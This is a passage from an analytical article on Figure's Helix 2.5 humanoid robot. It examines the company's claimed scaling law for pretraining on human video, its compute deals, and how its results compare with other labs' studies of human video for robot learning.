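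Figure doesn't seem to have published anything similar for Helix 2.5. By early December 2026, there was no sign of an independent test or a customer's account. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) describes Adcock as still promising robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes, while facing new scrutiny of his claims.

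## How prediction error changes with more human video

The 183 failures in the 30 homes would matter less if more video reliably reduced them. Figure says it has found a regular relation between the amount of human video and how well a policy predicts a humanoid's movements, the first anyone has measured on a humanoid. According to 极客公园, if Figure is right, Helix 2.5 fails mainly because its data, model and computing power are still too small, and the 56% will rise as all three grow.

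### Four amounts of video

Figure pretrained four models of the same size on different amounts of Index video, in the ratio 1:2:4:8. 腾讯科技 reports that each set contained all the videos in the smaller ones. Figure then fine-tuned the four models on the same task-specific data.

It then compared them on what 智东西 calls "held-out action-prediction loss", the average gap between predicted and actual movements in recordings kept out of training. The loss fell each time the amount of video doubled.

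Figure found that training on more video of people reduced the network's errors in predicting a robot's movements, even though the amount of robot data stayed the same. So the improvement carried over from human bodies to a robot's. This is more surprising than if the network had only become better at predicting what people do next, which should happen with more video of people.

Longer training may explain part of the change in prediction error. If each model went through its videos once, the model with the most video got eight times as many weight updates as the one with the least. Training the model with the least video for eight times as long on the same videos would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more video, but the accounts don't mention such a run.

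It's also unclear where the held-out recordings came from. Figure collected no training data in the 30 homes, so the recordings may well come from the same places as the task-specific data. If so, the loss measures how well a policy predicts movements in familiar rooms, whereas Index is supposed to help in unfamiliar ones.

### A power law with a floor

In language, vision and other areas of machine learning, error often falls along a *power law* as the amount of data grows, according to *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024). Researchers use such curves to predict how well a model will do and to plan how much data to collect. A common version is

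$$L(D) = E + A \cdot D^{-\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the amount of pretraining data and *L* is the loss. *E* is the loss that remains however much data the developer adds. *A* is the loss above *E* when *D* is 1, and $\alpha$ sets how fast that part shrinks as *D* grows.

Several things could set a floor on prediction error in Figure's experiment. Two operators may start with different corners of the quilt, and a policy can't always predict from a camera image which corner the operator will choose. The fixed size of the model limits how much it can learn from the videos. Human video also contains little information about the robot's own joints and fingertip sensors, so some errors would probably go away only with more robot data.

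The accounts don't give Figure's losses, so the following example uses invented ones. Let *E* be 0.20, *A* be 0.10 and $\alpha$ be 0.32. Since $2^{-0.32}$ is about 0.8, each doubling removes a fifth of the error above the floor:

| Relative amount of video | Loss | Fall from this doubling | Fall per unit of added video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.2800 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.2640 | 0.0160 | 0.0080 |
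| 8 | 0.2512 | 0.0128 | 0.0032 |
| 16 | 0.2410 | 0.0102 | 0.0013 |
| 32 | 0.2328 | 0.0082 | 0.0005 |

On this curve, halving the error above the floor takes about 8.6 times as much video. The values in the last column shrink so quickly because each doubling requires as much new video as has already been collected.

For the same reason, progress slows when uploads arrive at a constant rate. If Index held 2.6 million uploaded hours in late August, which is only a guess, adding 35 minutes of video a second would double it in about 52 days. The next doubling would take 103 days and the one after that 206. Growing a hundredfold would take 14 years, so Figure can't get far along the curve without collecting video much faster.

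### What a forecast from three points can test

Before training the largest model, Figure predicted its loss from the results of the smaller ones. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in loss between the smallest and largest datasets.

In the invented example, the total change is 0.0488, so a miss of 0.54% would be less than 0.0003. Figure's forecast was good compared with two simple guesses in this example. Someone who assumed that the last doubling would make no difference would miss by 26% of the total change, and someone who assumed that it would help exactly as much as the previous one would miss by 6.6%.

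腾讯科技 and 智东西 both describe the forecast as accurate to four decimal places. If the predicted and measured losses agreed to four decimals, they differed by less than 0.0001. Since that difference was 0.54% of the total change, eight times as much video lowered the loss by less than 0.02. That would be a substantial improvement from a starting loss of 0.1 but a tiny one from 2. However, Figure may only have stated its forecast to four decimals, in which case we can't put this limit on the improvement.

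The curve with a floor has three free parameters, *E*, *A* and $\alpha$, and three points are enough to determine them exactly. With doublings, the calculation is simple. If the first doubling lowers the loss by $d_1$ and the second by $d_2$, the curve predicts that the third will lower it by

$$d_3 = \frac{d_2^2}{d_1}$$

In the example, that is 0.016² / 0.02 = 0.0128. Such a curve will perfectly fit almost any three losses that fall by shrinking steps, so only the fourth model tests it.

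It is fairly demanding because the calculation magnifies small errors. If the third loss in the example were too high by 1% of the total change, the forecast would be off by 2.6%. To get within 0.54%, Figure needed very steady measurements, a curve with fewer free parameters, or some luck. Repeating the runs with different random starting weights would show which, but the accounts mention only one model per dataset size.

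They don't give Figure's formula either. The closest is 中财网's *Figure Helix 2.5突破零样本泛化 人形机器人量产拐点临近* (2026), a Chinese financial report citing analysts who describe a strict power law between pretraining scale and performance, without giving an exponent or mentioning a floor. "Performance" is also misleading, since Figure measured prediction error.

Figure might instead have fitted a curve on which every doubling lowers the loss by the same amount. In the example, this curve would miss the fourth point by 12% of the total change, so the fourth model's result would rule it out. But if the gain from each doubling were only about 1% smaller than the gain from the one before, both curves would pass Figure's test.

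How far the curve continues is more uncertain than its exact shape. Figure's forecast covered a single doubling of the data, but the company hopes to grow Index a hundredfold, which is more than six doublings. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that new videos will start to repeat the same kinds of homes, or that a model of fixed size will reach the limit of what it can learn. Either could flatten the curve soon after the last measured point.

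### Why better predictions may not finish more chores

A test on recordings avoids an important difficulty of real chores, where one mistake by the robot can lead to another. In the test, the policy's next input comes from the operator's recording, whatever the policy predicts.

Suppose a chore takes *T* movements, the policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of slipping at each one, and a slip spoils every movement after it. The expected number of spoiled movements is then roughly

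$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

At ten movements a second, a four-minute attempt at making a bed has 2,400 movements. If the policy slipped once in 10,000 movements, it would make an average of 0.24 mistakes on a recording of that length. On the robot, the same error rate would spoil about 288 movements in the worst case, where the policy never recovers from a mistake. Helix 2.5 does recover from some mistakes, but the loss doesn't measure how often, because the operator's recording always puts the policy back on track.

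The loss is also an average over all instants, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose 95% of a recording shows walking and reaching, with a loss of 0.25, and 5% shows gripping, with a loss of 0.50. The average is 0.2625. If more video lowers the loss for walking and reaching to 0.23 but raises the loss for gripping to 0.60, the average falls to 0.2485 even though the robot drops more towels.

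Prediction error can also understate how good a policy is. A policy that sends the robot round the left side of the bed scores poorly if the operator went round the right, even though the robot can make the bed either way. The success rate could therefore improve faster than the prediction error suggests.

To get a feel for how much this matters, suppose a trial fails whenever the robot makes at least one slip that it can't recover from. If slips are independent and there are *s* of them per trial on average, the success rate is $e^{-s}$, and 56% corresponds to *s* = 0.58. More video might reduce these slips in proportion to the whole loss, or only in proportion to the part above the floor. Using the invented curve, and assuming that Helix 2.5 corresponds to the largest of the four datasets, the success rates would be:

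| Video compared with Helix 2.5 | Loss | Slips follow the whole loss | Slips follow the part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.2512 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 times | 0.2410 | 57% | 63% |
| 8 times | 0.2262 | 59% | 74% |
| 100 times | 0.2116 | 61% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 0.2000 | 63% | 100% |

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the loss at a hundred times the data would not show whether the robot would finish 61% or 88% of its chores.

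Success rates for each of the four models would settle much of this, but the accounts report success rates only with and without Index pretraining. Eight times as much video added about 6 percentage points if the model with the least video succeeded 50% of the time, or about 41 if it succeeded 15% of the time. To measure that model's success rate, Figure would need to run another 420 trials in the 30 homes, as many as it ran for the policies without pretraining.

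Sunday's folding tests increased the amount of human data in the same steps as Figure's, from an eighth to all of it. Most of the improvement in Sunday's robot in unfamiliar conditions came from the first eighth, and the rest was only slightly more than chance could explain. Folding one garment leaves less room for improvement than tidying 14 toys, so Figure's results may not follow the same pattern. But if they did, a smooth fall in the loss wouldn't show it.

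Other researchers have published the missing kind of result, which is how well robots score on tasks. The 2024 study of robots folding towels and pouring water based its scaling curves on scores from actual trials in new places. Physical Intelligence also reports task scores at several levels of pretraining when it measures what human video adds.

### Generalist's earlier scaling results

The robotics startup Generalist reported a scaling law before Figure did, with GEN-0 in 2025. According to 极客公园, Generalist related results on later tasks to the amount of pretraining data, model size and the computing power used for training. Generalist then used more data and larger models for GEN-1 and GEN-1.5.

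Figure's claim to be first therefore covers only transfer from videos of people to a humanoid, whereas Generalist trained on robot manipulation data. The distinction matters commercially because anyone with a phone can film themselves folding towels, but it doesn't show that human video is the better investment. The two companies used different data and robots, so a steeper curve for one wouldn't show that an hour of its data is more useful.

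Generalist's experiments have the advantage of varying model size, since a small model may stop benefiting from extra data at a point where a larger one would keep improving. Figure's four models were all the same size, so its curve can't show where that point lies or how much a larger model would help.

### What Figure has staked on the trend

Figure committed to scaling before it published the curve. When it publicly launched Index in late August 2026, it promised to spend over $1 billion on data and computing within twelve months. It also said unpublished results were "already validating" its view that generalisation depends on data.

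Figure had paid contributors $15 million by then. If half of the billion went to contributors at the same average price, it would buy 33 times as much video, or about five doublings. On the invented curve, that would remove roughly two thirds of the error above the floor. The actual share for contributors is unknown, and varied video may get more expensive once the easiest homes are in the dataset.

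On 3 September, two weeks before releasing Helix 2.5, Figure signed an agreement with the cloud company Nscale. Figure says the initial commitment is for $3.5 billion of computing, which the companies intend to raise to over $6 billion. They plan to deploy up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processors, starting in Barstow, Texas, in the second half of 2027. The twelve-month period for spending the $1 billion will be mostly over by then, so the two commitments probably overlap little.

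The $3.5 billion commitment exceeds Figure's total funding, which eWeek's *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* puts at nearly $2 billion and ServerNews' *Figure AI потратит $3,5 млрд на аренду у Nscale ИИ-мощностей* (2026) at about $2.3 billion. eWeek points out that Figure hasn't paid the sum upfront.

It isn't clear how firmly Figure is bound to pay for the computing. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) describes Nscale as committing to supply it, while eWeek's headline describes Figure as committing the money. Figure's announcement doesn't explain what the company would owe if it needed less computing.

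Nscale will also become a Figure shareholder and Figure's preferred computing provider, according to Nscale (2026), so it is investing in a company that will buy its services. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has invested in both companies, according to *Nscale Figure deal* (Dina, 2026). Their backing is therefore weaker evidence that the scaling trend will hold than an investment from someone with nothing to sell to Figure.

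The scaling experiment supports the spending on video more directly than the spending on computing. Using more video does require more computing, since training the same model once on a hundred times as much video takes about a hundred times as much computation. But 腾讯科技 notes that Figure varied only the amount of data, so the curve can't show whether larger models would do better. If Figure uses Nscale's processors to train much larger versions of Helix, it will be relying on results like Generalist's or on experiments it hasn't published.

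## What experiments at other laboratories found

More than a dozen published studies have tested whether video of people helps robots learn, and most describe their data and training in more detail than Figure does. Human video helped in most of them, but by very different amounts, and their results conflict on how much robot data is needed.

### Robot demonstrations from many places

Before researchers turned to human video, they made robots less dependent on one room by recording robot demonstrations in many rooms. This can be quick for a simple task. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, four people working for one afternoon collected enough data for two policies to succeed about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. The study's curves are based on more than 15,000 robot trials, compared with Figure's 840.

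Physical Intelligence extended the idea to whole homes with π0.5. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the company removed the model's data sources one at a time and found that data from other robots and other environments was important for performance in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success wasn't statistically significant.

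We can learn little from that last result about the baseline missing from Figure's test, a policy that starts from a vision-language model. π0.5 already started from one, so the experiment measured only what further web data added. But π0.5 shows that a robot can learn to tidy unfamiliar homes without any human video, so the case for Index is mostly about cost.

### Physical Intelligence adds human video at fine-tuning

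Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether π0.5 could learn something from people that was missing from its robot data. They chose four tasks and filmed people doing each one:

| Task | What only the human video showed | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting bottles on a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
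| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs into cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of trials in which the robot finished the task. The third gives the share of items it put in the right bin, and the fourth gives the share of eggs it sorted correctly. Without the human video, the robot put eggs into cartons more or less at random, so its 57% is close to chance.

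The human video totaled only 14 hours. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software turned their hand movements into a path for the robot's gripper. The researchers didn't try to estimate when the gripper should open and close, so the model learned that from robot data alone. During fine-tuning, half the examples came from the human video and half from robot demonstrations of the most similar task.

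Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials. The 25-point gain on the dresser has a margin of error of about 20 points with 40 trials and 29 points with 20, so on its own it could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain gains on all four tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the improvement as roughly twofold, which fits the spice rack and the dresser but somewhat overstates the gain on the table.

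More surprisingly, human video helped only when the model had enough robot pretraining. The researchers repeated the experiment with less of it, ranging from the full π0.5 pretraining, which includes data from many other kinds of robot, down to a plain vision-language model with none. With no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the variety of scenes and tasks, adding human video brought no benefit. On the dresser task, it may have hurt performance until the model had more than half of the variety. The gains became large at three quarters and above, and data from other kinds of robot increased them further.

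The effect was clearest in the egg-sorting task. The score kept rising with human video, but without it the score stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data, which makes sense because none of that data showed sorting by colour. More robot data made the model better at learning from the same human video.

To look for an explanation, Kareer and colleagues plotted the embeddings that each fine-tuned model produced for human and robot recordings. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar embeddings close together in a two-dimensional plot. The human and robot examples formed separate groups when the model had no robot pretraining, but the groups overlapped when it had broad pretraining.

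This would explain the results quite well. If a network represents "hand above a brown egg" and "gripper above a brown egg" in unrelated ways, it can learn from the video where a hand should put brown eggs without learning where a gripper should. If the two representations are similar, what it learns about the hand also applies to the gripper. However, t-SNE can distort distances, and the maps show only that overlap and transfer increased together. Something else about broad pretraining could have caused both.

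For the eggs and the dresser, human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself, but it was clearly less useful for clearing the table. For the table, the team also tried 7.45 hours of demonstrations from a different robot arm, which helped in much the same way as human video but didn't match data from the robot itself either. The wrist cameras helped with the dresser and the table but made little difference to the other two tasks, so the lack of close-up views in most phone video probably matters only for some chores.

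None of the robot data came from the kitchen or bedroom, but people had filmed themselves in those same rooms. Figure's test was harder in this respect, because the company collected no training data in the 30 homes where it ran the test.

*UniWAM* (2026) found a similar threshold after pretraining a model on between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human video. Adding the video worsened performance in unfamiliar conditions at the smaller sizes and improved it from about 1,000 hours. Since both kinds of data grew together, it's unclear whether the model needed more robot data or just more human video.

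### NVIDIA pretrains on human video first

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, followed the same order as Figure, pretraining a model on human video before using any robot data. The researchers published many of the numbers that are missing for Helix 2.5. Their model learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks. Homes made up 9.5% of the hours, less than half the share of shops and consumer goods.

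To label the video, software estimated the camera's path and the positions of 21 points on each hand. The researchers then calculated how the wrist moved and mapped the fingers onto a robot hand with 22 joints. The finger labels were essential, because a model pretrained on wrist movements alone often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

The team pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in new videos. The losses fit this line almost perfectly:

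$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but the loss would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula works if *D* is in thousands of hours. The loss then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by about 0.002 with each doubling. It would still reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the real curve must flatten before then. The rough guess for all uploads to Index is 2.6 million hours, which is too close to that limit to use the formula as a guide to what Index can do.

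Zheng and colleagues also tested the models on a robot, which Figure did not do in its scaling experiment. The robot was a wheeled humanoid with its base and torso held still, and the five tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. Before the tests, they trained each model on 100 robot demonstrations per task, or 20 for the shirt. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

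This is the best published evidence that lower prediction error on human video is associated with better robot performance. But it concerns skill more than new surroundings, and a robot that became much better with a syringe in the laboratory could still fail in someone's kitchen. The researchers used an image overlay to put the objects in the same starting positions for each test, whereas Figure's staff scattered objects in new positions in 30 homes.

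Pretraining on human video alone improved average task completion by more than 55% over a model with no human pretraining. The full recipe, which adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, raised the average success rate by 54%, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points. In the added stage, people and robots do the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data.

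The extra stage mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the full recipe scored 0.88 at folding a shirt. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles with one robot demonstration per bottle. Models trained without the 20,000 hours or without the extra stage failed.

A second study, *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026), tested a humanoid, keeping the robot demonstrations fixed while increasing the amount of human data. Average progress on real tasks rose at every step, from 59.9% with no human data to 80.4% with all of it. Returns diminished quickly, as the first 5% of the human data added 4.3 points and the last 50% added 4.0.

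### Human video against robot data

Figure compared Index with no pretraining at all. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, ran a more demanding comparison, between 5,000 hours of human video and 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Both models started from Wan 2.2, a network that generates video, and learned to predict future frames as well as movements. Researchers call this a *world-action model*. Both then trained on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. Their errors in predicting a robot's movements were:

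| Pretraining data | The 15 practised tasks | 25 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Human video and robot data gave similar results on the practised tasks, but human video was clearly better on the others. On those, error fell steadily as the amount of human video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours, while more robot data hardly helped. Ma and colleagues attribute this to robot recordings coming from a limited set of laboratory scenes, while people film in homes, workshops and outdoors.

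Comparing the data by the hour favours human video, because people work faster and pause less. In the 100-hour sets, the human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences and the robot data about 8,000. The gap in results might be smaller with equal numbers of sequences, but hours are probably the fairer unit for someone deciding what to collect.

On a real two-armed robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. Wan 2.2 with no pretraining on either people or robots succeeded in 40% and 0%. These trials don't show that human video is better than robot data, although the paper's abstract reads as if they do. The only evidence for that is prediction error, which can be a poor guide to whether a robot completes tasks.

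*Open-HumanWAM* (2026), by many of the same researchers, added human video to robot data instead of replacing the robot data. In simulated scenes that differed from the demonstrations, a model pretrained on 14,618 hours of robot data succeeded 70.8% of the time, no better than one pretrained on 8,475 hours. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised the success rate to 74.4%, a small gain for so much video. In scenes like the demonstrations, success stayed near 89%.

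*HuRo* (2026), which edited videos to make the people in them look like robots, also found that human video helped more in unfamiliar conditions. The average score rose by 20 points in familiar conditions (from 68.1% to 88.4%) and by 37 points in unfamiliar ones (from 34.9% to 72.2%). This makes it plausible that Index helped mainly with the new homes.

### Where human video helped little

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot training data fixed at 354 hours and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a 1,853-hour set. One model's success rate in simulated tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and another's from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials per result, each gain has a margin of error of about 9 points, so either could be due to chance.

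In the same experiment, the video reduced errors in predicting the wrist's path by between 10% and 20%, but didn't consistently reduce errors in predicting its rotation or the positions of the fingertips. Yuan and colleagues suspect that small mistakes in estimating hand positions hide the fine movements. Those movements matter for folding towels, where a robot has to get its fingers under a single layer of cloth. EgoScale's robot did benefit from finger labels, but EgoScale used over ten times as much video.

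Everyday video is also harder to use than video that people film for robots. Li, Prakash and colleagues (*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, 2026) tested a robot arm on six tasks in new environments. Trained on robot data alone, it succeeded 12% of the time. Three common ways of adding 28 hours of video of people cooking naturally raised this only to between 15% and 18%.

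The researchers' own recipe reached about 42%. It matched the apparent size of objects between the human and robot cameras, used separate parts of the network to handle human and robot movements, and gave the robot data more weight. Good labels also mattered a lot: the recipe needed hand positions calculated from several cameras to reach 42%, and it reached 25% with positions estimated from a single moving camera, which is all a typical phone video would offer.

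Li and colleagues also varied the number of places where they had recorded robot demonstrations:

| Places with robot demonstrations | Robot data only | With human video | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 |

The robot did exactly as well with human video and robot data from five places as it did with robot data from ten places and no human video. The 28 hours of cooking video therefore helped about as much as five extra places, or 250 demonstrations per task. The gain shrank as the robot data became more varied, so Figure's 48-point gain could depend heavily on how many places its task-specific data came from.

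How a policy learns from video can also determine the result. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues compared 89 policies at the Toyota Research Institute. They converted 2,271 hours of human video, along with robot video, into latent actions, which are short codes for what changes between frames. Training on these codes helped when robot data was scarce, but not when it was plentiful. Written descriptions of the same human videos improved results on unseen tasks, as did ordinary pictures paired with text.

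Pictures and text were among the most useful additions in Toyota's tests, so the missing vision-language baseline looks more important, and Index's captions could be quite valuable if Figure used them. Latent actions could still be useful, though. *ConLA* (2026) reports that LAPA, an earlier latent-action method, gained almost nothing from using human instead of robot video, but that a revised method beat LAPA by 15.9% when both learned from human video.

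Two other studies found that the benefit of human video depends on also training with some closely matching robot data. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues repeated the same experiments at several universities with three kinds of robot. More human data reliably helped only when the training also included people and robots doing the same task in similar scenes. In *DexRoam* (2026), robots never succeeded when trained on 50 human demonstrations per task without any robot demonstrations. With 25 robot demonstrations added, one model did at least as well as with 50 robot demonstrations alone. The DexRoam researchers conclude that human data "amplifies rather than replaces robot data".

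DexRoam halved the robot data needed, which resembles Figure's claim about Helix 02 and comes from a better-controlled comparison. However, the people in DexRoam demonstrated the same tasks that the robot had to do, while Index mostly shows other tasks.

### The designs side by side

The studies differ so much in their robots and tests that the sizes of their gains can't be ranked. The table includes Figure's test for comparison:

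| Study | Robot | Human video | What varied | Test setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | Arms with grippers, some on a mobile base | 14 hours, at fine-tuning | Human video; breadth of robot pretraining | Rooms, objects and a sorting rule shown only by people | Gains of 10 to 39 points; none with narrow pretraining |
| Zheng and colleagues | Wheeled humanoid with 22-joint hands | Up to 20,000 hours | Amount of human video | Repeated laboratory set-ups | Score from 0.30 to 0.71 |
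| Ma and colleagues | Two-armed robot | 5,000 hours | Human video or no pretraining | New objects | 0% to 90% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | Simulated | 45,938 hours | Human video added to robot data | Altered scenes | 70.8% to 74.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Simulated | 1,853 hours | 1% or all of the human video | Simulated tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Robot arm | 28 hours | Human video; number of places | Four new environments per task | 12% to 42% with three training places |
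| Lin and colleagues | Two arms, mostly simulated | 2,271 hours | Way of using the video | Unseen tasks and altered scenes | Captions helped; latent actions didn't with plentiful robot data |
| Figure | Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unpublished amount | Human video or no pretraining | Whole chores in 30 new homes | 8% to 56% |

### Why Physical Intelligence and Figure got different results

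Physical Intelligence's model learned nothing useful from human video until it had broad robot pretraining, but Figure reports a large gain from pretraining on human video alone. If both results are right, some difference between the experiments must explain why they disagree.

Others besides Figure have reported such a gain. EgoScale and HumanScale also trained on human video before any robot data, and both found large improvements. Broad robot pretraining is therefore one way to make human video useful, but evidently not the only one. Starting from a vision-language model can't explain EgoScale's success, because Physical Intelligence's least-trained model also started from one and gained nothing from human video.

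The amount of video is probably the biggest difference. Physical Intelligence used 3 to 5 hours per task. From that, a model without robot pretraining had to learn both what the hand was doing and how a hand corresponds to a gripper. EgoScale's weakest result came from 1,000 hours, about 70 times Physical Intelligence's total. But Li and colleagues got a large gain from 28 hours, so a small amount can be enough if the training method suits it.

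The order of training may also matter. Physical Intelligence mixed human and robot examples during fine-tuning, which lets a network learn them as two separate problems, and the t-SNE maps suggest that it did. When human video comes first, fine-tuning for the robot starts from weights that the video has already shaped, so the network can't as easily learn the robot's movements in isolation. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing the same video used before fine-tuning and during it.

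The two companies also used the video for different purposes. Physical Intelligence's egg-sorting rule appeared only in the human video, so the robot had to learn it from people. Figure's task-specific data already showed every chore from start to finish, and Index only had to help the robot do the same chore elsewhere. That seems easier, but Physical Intelligence also tested its robot in new rooms, with the spice rack and dresser tasks, and found the same dependence on robot pretraining.

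Pretraining on human video works even for robots without humanlike bodies, though a similar body may help. Figure 03 has a head camera and five-fingered hands, so its movements are closer to those in the videos than a gripper's are. The gains on EgoScale's robot and on the other humanoid are consistent with a benefit from this similarity. But HumanScale represented actions as arm positions and gripper states, and its gain was even larger. EgoScale's pretraining also helped a smaller humanoid with three-fingered hands, raising success by over 30 points on two tasks after some additional training on that robot.

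Fine-tuning could resolve much of the conflict. "Human video alone" describes only Helix 2.5's pretraining, and Figure then fine-tuned the model on an unknown amount of task-specific data. DexRoam's robots failed without robot demonstrations, and EgoScale's human pretraining wasn't enough when only one robot demonstration was available. If Figure used a lot of varied task-specific data, its result would fit the common finding that human video lets robots learn more from the same robot data.

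Figure's random starting weights remain unusual. EgoScale, HumanScale and EgoStudy all began with networks that had already learned from internet pictures or video, so they don't show that human video can replace that earlier training too. Researchers could test the main disagreement directly by pretraining Physical Intelligence's least-trained model on 20,000 hours of human video and then repeating the egg test. If the robot learned to sort by colour, a large amount of human video could replace varied robot data.

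## Why video of many homes might help in a new one

Pretraining on Index raised Helix 2.5's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%, and at least four explanations are plausible. The videos may cover so many rooms and objects that a new home usually resembles something in them. The network may have learned to ignore things like wallpaper and lighting. It may have learned general movements, including how people recover from mistakes. Or pretraining may have given it starting weights that let it learn more from the same task-specific data.

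All four could be true at once, but each suggests something different for Figure to film next. If rooms matter most, for example, Figure should film in new homes rather than film more hours in the homes it already has.

### Covering more rooms and objects

Say that five features of a bedroom affect bed-making, such as the height of the bed and the gap beside the wall, and that each comes in four equally common versions. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 kinds of bedroom. If a policy can handle only the kinds in its training data, its chance of coping with a new bedroom after training on *n* random ones is

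$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^n$$

This is 3% after 30 bedrooms, 62% after 1,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. A few dozen places would be far too few for demonstrations to cover, and it would take something on the scale of Index.

A network that learns about bed height and wall gaps separately needs far fewer examples. After 30 bedrooms, there is a 99.9% chance that every feature of the next one has already appeared in one of them, though not in the same combination. This may be why 32 places were enough for the simple towel fold in the 2024 study of data scaling. Real networks probably fall between these two extremes.

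If coverage explains most of the gain, the sceptics that 极客公园 describes are right, and Helix 2.5 has only learned to imitate across a wider range of situations. But a robot that works in any home similar to one of the many thousands in its training videos would still be useful to a lot of customers.

Figure could test this by holding the hours fixed and varying the number of homes, for example by comparing 50,000 hours from 500 homes with 50,000 hours from 50,000 homes. But more homes usually means more people, and Figure writes that each contributor brings new surroundings and objects as well as "their own idiosyncratic way of completing a task". Figure could use booked visits to separate the effect of more homes from the effect of more people, because the same workers film in many customers' homes. It could pretrain one model on videos from the workers' own homes and another on an equal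 number of hours from their customers' homes.

### Ignoring changes that don't matter

We can split a policy into two parts:

$$\pi(o) = h(\phi(o))$$

Here $\phi$ turns the camera image *o* into a list of features, and *h* turns those features into a movement. If $\phi$ gives the same features whether the wallpaper is blue or white, the robot moves the same way in both rooms. A network that starts with random weights has to learn $\phi$ from the task-specific data alone. If the wallpaper in those recordings happens to appear with a certain hand movement, the network may learn to use the wallpaper to choose the movement.

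Kareer and colleagues mention earlier research that used human video to train only the visual part of a policy. Those policies benefited from the variety of the images, but the video couldn't directly improve how they predicted movements.

Ignoring too much is also a problem, since the robot must reach differently for a higher bed. In the simulated tests of *LIBERO-Plus*, moving the camera usually hurt performance far more than changing the lighting or background. But the models tested had already learned from internet pictures. Figure's unpretrained policy hadn't, so it may well have failed in many homes just because they looked different.

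To find out, Figure could keep the image-processing part of the pretrained network, reset everything else to random weights and fine-tune as before. A success rate near 56% would mean that the visual features account for most of the gain. Figure could also test this without any new training, by hanging different curtains in a room where it recorded demonstrations and running its two existing policies there.

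### Learning movements and recoveries

People filming their housework drop socks or pull the quilt too far, then correct these mistakes. Demonstrations for robots may contain fewer such corrections, especially if the developer throws out failed attempts. According to 腾讯科技, Figure considers it an important effect of Index pretraining that the robot can recover from errors.

Better recovery from slips could in principle account for the entire gain. If unrecovered slips occur independently and each one ruins a trial, the unpretrained policy's 8.3% success rate corresponds to an average of 2.49 such slips per trial, and the pretrained policy's 56.4% corresponds to 0.57. A policy that slipped as often as the unpretrained one, but recovered from 77% of the slips that ruined the unpretrained policy's trials, would therefore succeed 56% of the time.

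Kareer and colleagues found some direct evidence that models learn more than visual features from human video. For the spice rack and dresser tasks, their model first names the next step in words and then produces the movement. When they used human video to train only the naming of steps, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by going for a bottle already on the tray. When they used it to train only the movements, the model kept naming "pick up a bottle" as the next step long after the robot had picked one up. Using the video to train both worked best.

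General movements and recoveries should help in familiar rooms too, since a robot can drop a towel anywhere, whereas coverage should help mainly in new rooms. Pretraining helped Sunday's folding robot almost entirely in unfamiliar conditions, because the robot already folded well where it had trained. This suggests that coverage or visual features mattered more than recoveries, at least for folding one garment. The robot in *HuRo* also improved in familiar conditions, though less than in unfamiliar ones, which looks more like a mixture of these effects.

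Figure could settle much of this by running both policies at the sites where it collected the task-specific data. Testers could also occasionally pull a towel out of the robot's hand, in the same way for both policies, and count how often each recovers.

### Making the demonstrations go further

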